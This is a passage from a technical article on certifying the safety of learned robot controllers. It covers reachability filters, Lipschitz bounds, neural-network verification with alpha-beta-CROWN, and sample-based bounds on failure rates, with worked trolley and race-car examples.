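δ(τ+1) = A δ(τ) + B d(τ) + e(τ)

Here A describes how much of the deviation remains after the correction, B translates the disturbance into a change of state, and e is the linearisation error, the part that a linear formula leaves out. The filter applies the same formula to whole sets:

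R(τ+1) = A R(τ) ⊕ B D ⊕ E(τ)

The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other, and E is a box that contains every possible linearisation error. R(τ) then contains every deviation that a sequence of disturbances in D could have caused. Adding the planned state to it gives the forward-reachable set.

The proposed action has to pass two tests at every step of the plan. No state in the forward-reachable set may lie in the failure set, allowing for the size of the car. The corrections must also stay within the car's acceleration and steering limits, because a controller at its limit can't respond more strongly to a larger deviation. If the action fails either test, the car follows the latest plan that passed.

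The trolley from the theory section shows why the second test matters. The undisturbed plan is to stand still in the middle of the track, and the tracking law u = −0.5x halves any deviation. If the disturbance can push by up to 0.3, the deviation can reach ±0.30 after one step and ±0.45 after two, and it never exceeds ±0.60. All of these positions are on the track, so the plan passes the first test. But when the trolley is 0.45 to the right, the tracking law requires a push of 0.225 and the motor can supply only 0.2, so the plan fails the second test. The adversary that always pushed left had missed this failure.

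The rejection comes early, since the trolley doesn't leave the track until step 8. Hsu and colleagues mention a refinement in which K is weakened until the correction fits within the limits. For the trolley, the deviations then grow to ±0.55, ±0.65 and so on up to ±1.05 at step 8, the same step at which the worst disturbance causes a failure. With a disturbance limit of 0.2, the deviations never exceed ±0.40, so the motor can always make the correction and plans of any length pass.

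Hsu and colleagues prove that once a plan passes, the filter keeps the system out of the failure set for at least H + 1 ticks under every disturbance in D. Each later action that passes restarts the count. For the race car, a horizon of 50 steps gives 5.1 seconds. If no new action passes in that time, the certified plan runs out and the learned controller takes over without a guarantee.

They note that the guarantee would last indefinitely if every plan had to end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. In the gameplay filter, the low, four-legged stance serves as this set. Such a set is not easy to find for the race car. Stopping isn't enough, because in this model the disturbance can move even a stationary car sideways.

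### Safe rates and extra overrides

To test the filter, Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the learned controller could stay safe but the driving policy alone would break a constraint. They attacked the car with the disturbance from the exact solution, limited to 0.1 in each of the five state equations, and averaged the results over three training runs.

The filter that checks every disturbance had a safe rate of 100% with the 50-step horizon. A filter that simulated a match against the learned adversary had a safe rate of 99%, and one that relied on the sign of the critic's estimate had 94%. Raising the critic filter's threshold from zero to 0.05 increased its safe rate to 100%.

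The safe rates alone are weak evidence that the set-based filter is better. One percent of 395 states is about four, and 395 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. As in the offline comparison, the exact disturbance may also not be the worst one for the controller under test. However, a theorem supports the set-based filter, while the critic's threshold needed manual tuning, which is risky on a larger system with no exact disturbance to tune it against.

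The set-based filter provides a guarantee, but it intervened more often than the simulated match and about as often as the critic with the higher threshold. The simulated match came close to the exact solution in both safety and number of interventions. Some of the set-based filter's extra caution is unavoidable, because it must reject an action if any disturbance in D could defeat the fallback plan, even when a different response might have saved the car.

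### Does a 5% wider disturbance cover the linearisation error?

The theorem requires E to contain every linearisation error. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by widening the limit on each disturbance by 5%, from 0.1 to 0.105. They don't derive this figure, but the car's equations are simple enough to test it:

forward speed = v cos ψ + dₓ

sideways speed = v sin ψ + d_y

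where v is the car's speed and ψ its heading.

Suppose the plan is to drive straight ahead at 1 metre per second, while the disturbance pushes the car forwards and to the left, at 0.1 metres per second in each direction. To cancel both pushes and stop drifting further from the plan, the car has to slow to about 0.9 metres per second and turn right by about 0.11 radians, or six degrees.

The linear formula calculates the effect of the turn at the planned speed of 1, but the actual speed is 0.9. It therefore predicts that the turn cancels a sideways push of 0.111, when the turn cancels only 0.100. To reproduce the car's true motion, the formula would need a sideways disturbance of 0.111, which exceeds the widened limit of 0.105.

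In this example, the limit would need to be about 11% wider. It would need to be just over 5% wider at 2 metres per second, the highest starting speed in the experiments, and about 22% wider at 0.5 metres per second. So the 5% allowance does not cover the linearisation error in general.

This doesn't prove that the car can leave the computed set. The example uses only two of the five disturbances, and the set allows for all five. The shortfall is also small, adding up to about three centimetres over five seconds even if the tracking controller did not correct it. But the theorem no longer strictly applies to the filter as tested, so the filter's perfect safe rate is an experimental result, not a confirmation of the proof. A sound version would calculate E from the curvature of the equations over the current set, which would probably make the sets larger and the overrides more frequent.

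### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a controller together with an adversary, but the certificate doesn't depend on the adversary. The simpler of their two methods uses no linearisation. In their main example, a drone has to overtake another on the way through a gate, and must reach its target as well as avoid danger.

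A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Let L be this constant for the effect of the state on the next state, and M the constant for the effect of the disturbance. Two runs with the same control inputs, one disturbed and one not, can then differ after t ticks by at most

Δ(t) = Lᵗ r + (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) M c

where r is the distance between their starting states and c is the largest possible disturbance. The method simulates one undisturbed run and subtracts from each safety margin the most that a deviation of Δ(t) could take away. It treats the distance to the target in the same way. If the drone still arrives safely, the certificate covers every starting state within r of the simulated one and every disturbance in D.

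The weakness of this method is that Δ can grow quickly. If L is 1.1 and the disturbance can shift the state by 0.005 per tick, two runs from the same state could be 0.16 apart after 15 ticks and 5.8 apart after 50. Even when L is 1, the bound can be poor because the control inputs are fixed in advance and nothing corrects the deviation. For the trolley with a disturbance limit of 0.2, Δ grows by 0.2 per step, so the certificate fails at step 6. The trolley's real controller reacts to the trolley's position and always keeps it within 0.4 of the middle.

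The second method of Li, Lee and colleagues is less pessimistic but slower. It uses second-order cone programming, a kind of convex optimisation, to find the lowest margin over a set that contains every state the system could have reached. Computation for both methods grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, unlike computation on a grid. Both could run ten times a second, with horizons of 15 ticks for the drones and 30 for a simulated car overtaking on a highway.

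The drone problem has 12 state variables and the highway problem has 10. From random starting states in the learned safe set, the controller succeeded in 88.9% of the drone runs and 99.2% of the highway runs. It succeeded in every run from states that the cone-programming method had certified, and those states are also backed by a proof. The disturbances were random, so an adversary might have lowered the first two success rates further.

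The real drone overtook its rival from all 50 certified starting states that the researchers sampled. They excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries and motion-tracking failures. Excluding them was fair in a test of the theorem, because D contained only the uncertainty in the other drone's acceleration. But the crashes also illustrate that a certificate may cover only a small part of what can go wrong on a real machine.

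Li, Lee and colleagues multiply each margin in their value function by γᵗ. This shrinks the margin but never changes its sign, so discounting can no longer give a distant crash a positive value. With γ = 0.99, a margin of −0.5 after 100 ticks counts as −0.18, whereas the slow attack in the theory section had a value of +0.13. If γ is very small, distant margins shrink so close to zero that numerical errors can change their sign.

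The certificate assumes that the Lipschitz constants and the limit on the disturbance are known and correct. The Lipschitz constants are easy to calculate for the drones, whose equations are nearly those of an accelerating point mass. A walking robot is much harder to certify because a tiny difference in height when a foot strikes the ground can determine whether the leg's speed changes abruptly. The Lipschitz constant may therefore be too large to certify even a few time steps.

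### Verifying the neural network

The two methods above certify a planned run. A verifier can instead try to prove a property of the controller for every state in a region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a leading program for proving properties of neural networks.

The verifier treats the controller, the dynamics and the property as one calculation built from simple operations. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a lower and an upper bound, both straight lines. Combining these bounds from the output back to the input gives a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity of interest. If that bound is positive over the whole region, the property holds there.

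The trolley's controller can stand in for a very small network. Suppose the disturbance limit is 0.2, and the property to prove is that a trolley within 0.4 of the middle will still be within 0.4 after one step. A crude method would bound each part separately. The position is within ±0.4, the correction within ±0.2 and the disturbance within ±0.2, so the next position could be as far out as ±0.8. The verifier accounts for the correction always opposing the position, so it computes the next position as 0.5x + d, which stays within ±0.4. The same argument applies at every later step, so this one calculation proves that a trolley starting within 0.4 of the middle stays safe forever.

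Straight lines fit some operations poorly. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For z between −1 and 1, the best upper line is 0.5z + 0.5, which is too high by 0.5 at z = 0. If the verifier splits the range at zero, the ReLU is a straight line on each side and the error disappears. α,β-CROWN therefore keeps splitting the region into smaller boxes until it can prove the property in all of them. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

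The number of boxes also limits the method. Halving the range of each of 12 variables twice gives about 17 million boxes, and halving the range of each of the walking robot's 36 variables once gives about 69 billion. The verifier tries to split only the variables that matter most, so it may need far fewer. If it runs out of time before finishing, it returns "unknown", which is neither evidence of a failure nor a partial certificate for the whole region.

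Network size also limits these methods. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early attempts to combine network verification with a model of the robot often over-approximated the reachable sets so much that they could not prove safety even where it held. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of this kind of reachability analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons. The ISAACS controller for the race car, with three layers of 256 neurons, is near the upper end of that range.

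Motion planners with millions of neurons are intractable to verify directly. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* has the large network propose a path and uses a small, verified controller to follow it. The ISAACS filter uses a similar division. Neither method requires a proof about the large network, because a bad proposal only leads to a plan that fails the check.

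α,β-CROWN also needs the dynamics written as a series of operations it can bound, such as multiplication, sines and the usual neural-network functions. It can treat d as one more input with D as its range, so the proof covers every disturbance in D. It could also calculate a sound linearisation error for the race car. But the physics engine that Nguyen and colleagues used for their walking robots is a black box that returns only the next state. α,β-CROWN could verify a neural network trained to imitate the engine, but the proof would apply only to that network.

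A simulator alone can sometimes be enough to certify safety if the disturbance acts on what the controller observes. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) studies controllers that choose from a short list of actions. It uses network bounds to find which actions a disturbed observation could trigger, then explores the tree of those actions in a simulator. If three actions remain possible at each step, ten steps require at most 59,049 branches. The method doesn't work for gusts or pushes, which can take infinitely many values and act directly on the physical system.

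### Bounding the failure rate from samples

When no proof is feasible, a tester can run many simulations and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to learned safe sets. They draw N starting states at random from the set, simulate the controller from each, and count the failures, k. They then look for a failure rate ε that satisfies

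Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate were ε, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If this probability is at most β, the tester can state with confidence 1 − β that the true failure rate is at most ε.

With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. To show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs

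N ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) ≈ 6,904.3

or 6,905 independent runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 9,200. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, the size of the neural network or the form of the dynamics, which makes it far easier to apply than a proof.

Lin and Bansal tested it on three simulated vehicles that have to avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so an unlucky sample was practically impossible. When they allowed a few failures, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, the certified share of the state space grew from 56% to 81%. In a harder problem, landing a rocket between no-go zones, no part of the original learned set reached 99.99%. After they retrained the value network on simulated outcomes, 19% of the state space did.

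Conformal prediction leads to the same bound. It uses the fact that if N + 1 runs are interchangeable, the last one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. After N runs without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is therefore at most 1/(N + 1), averaged over all the samples the tester might have drawn. For 6,905 runs that is about 0.014%. The 0.1% limit is higher because it has to hold for nearly every sample, not just on average. Lin and Bansal prove that the conformal method is equivalent for this purpose to the scenario method, which comes from optimisation theory.

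The bound applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A robot whose daily work often puts it in a small region of unsafe states may fail much more often than one time in a thousand.

The bound also applies only to the disturbances in the sampled runs. Lin and Bansal assume no disturbances and leave the worst case to future work. A tester can include a learned adversary in the simulations, but the bound then covers only the failure rate against that adversary, not a stronger one. For example, starting from the middle of the track, the trolley would pass 6,905 runs, or a million, against the adversary that always pushes left, but fail every run against the one that always pushes right.

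Finally, the runs must be independent of the decisions that led to the controller, so developers who repair it after a failure need a new sample for the final version.

### Statistical bounds that include every disturbance

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) remove the adversary from the statistical bound in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*. Their simulated robot must be able to retreat to a safe area at any time as it discovers obstacles. A neural network predicts the states from which it can retreat.

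They sample starting states and simulate each retreat without any disturbance. They also prove a limit on how far a disturbance could move the robot from its simulated position by time t:

ρ(t) = at + ½ v b t²

Here a is the largest disturbance to the robot's velocity, b is the largest disturbance to its rate of turning, and v is its top speed. The first term is the position error from steady drift, and the second is the error from driving in an increasingly wrong direction. A simulated retreat counts as a success only if the robot still clears every obstacle and reaches the safe area when ρ(t) is subtracted from every margin.

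The statistical bound then gives a much stronger guarantee that, with the chosen confidence, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the starting states are safe against every disturbance in D. Only the choice of starting state is random, and a stronger adversary can't void the bound.

The drawback is that ρ grows over time. In the experiments, the disturbances were at most 0.02 along each axis and 0.01 in turning, with a top speed of 1 and a horizon of 8. ρ therefore reaches about 0.55 by the end, which is tolerable in an area 20 units wide. With the race car's disturbance limit of 0.1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, the same formula gives 3.2 metres after five seconds, on a road 1.2 metres wide. As in the Lipschitz method, the control inputs are fixed in advance. The ISAACS filter can handle larger disturbances because its tracking controller keeps bringing the car back to the plan.

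Muenprasitivej and Aksaray also avoid the common mistake of not correcting for multiple tests. They test several candidate safe sets to find the largest that passes, and each test is another chance to pass by luck, so they divide β by the number of candidates. With ten candidates and an overall confidence of 99.9%, each candidate would need 9,206 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1%, instead of the 6,905 needed for a single candidate. The candidates are nested, so one batch of simulations can test them all, as long as enough runs start inside the smaller sets.

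*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the system's next state and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to put an error range around each prediction. Reachability analysis then tracks all the states within these ranges over a fixed horizon. This is useful when nobody has reliable equations for the system, but the result holds only with a chosen probability.

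Conformal prediction also assumes that the data used to set the ranges and the data encountered in operation are interchangeable. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* points out that feedback control often violates this assumption, because the controller's actions affect which states come next.

### Searching first and proving what remains

A learned adversary can find failures with little computation, but it can't show that none exist. A verifier can show this, but it wastes a great deal of time if the property it is checking is false.

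α,β-CROWN already combines the two. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe how it first looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the property from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes one quick set of bounds, and only if these are inconclusive does it start to split the region. It continues to search for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find.

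Developers of a controller could work in the same order. They would attack it with newly trained adversaries and repair it until the attacks stop working, then try to prove safety for as many starting states as possible. The next round of attacks could begin with the states that remain unproved, since any remaining failure must start from one of them.

Suppose a proof covers 98% of the starting states, and sampled runs against the strongest known adversary bound the failure rate in the other 2% at 1%. The overall failure rate against that adversary is then at most 0.02%. Against an unknown, stronger adversary, it could be as high as 2%, the share of starting states the proof doesn't cover. A report should give both bounds. Extending the proof to more starting states would lower the 2% bound, but more sampling would not.

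Proofs can also strengthen methods that currently rely on samples. The inequality behind ConDR would keep the method's errors on the safe side even if the model were wrong by up to a fixed amount, but Givens and colleagues checked the inequality only at random points. A verifier could in principle check every point in a region, though it may not finish for a network with 13 inputs.

How much a proof can cover depends mainly on the system. The race car has smooth, known equations and only five variables, so a filter can check every disturbance while the car is moving. The 12-variable drone problem allows certificates over short horizons. For walking robots, researchers still depend on learned adversaries. Oh and colleagues' 2026 filter for their jumping robot has a proof that it withstands every disturbance in D, but the proof assumes exact safety values, and the robot uses learned values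 and a learned disturbance policy instead.
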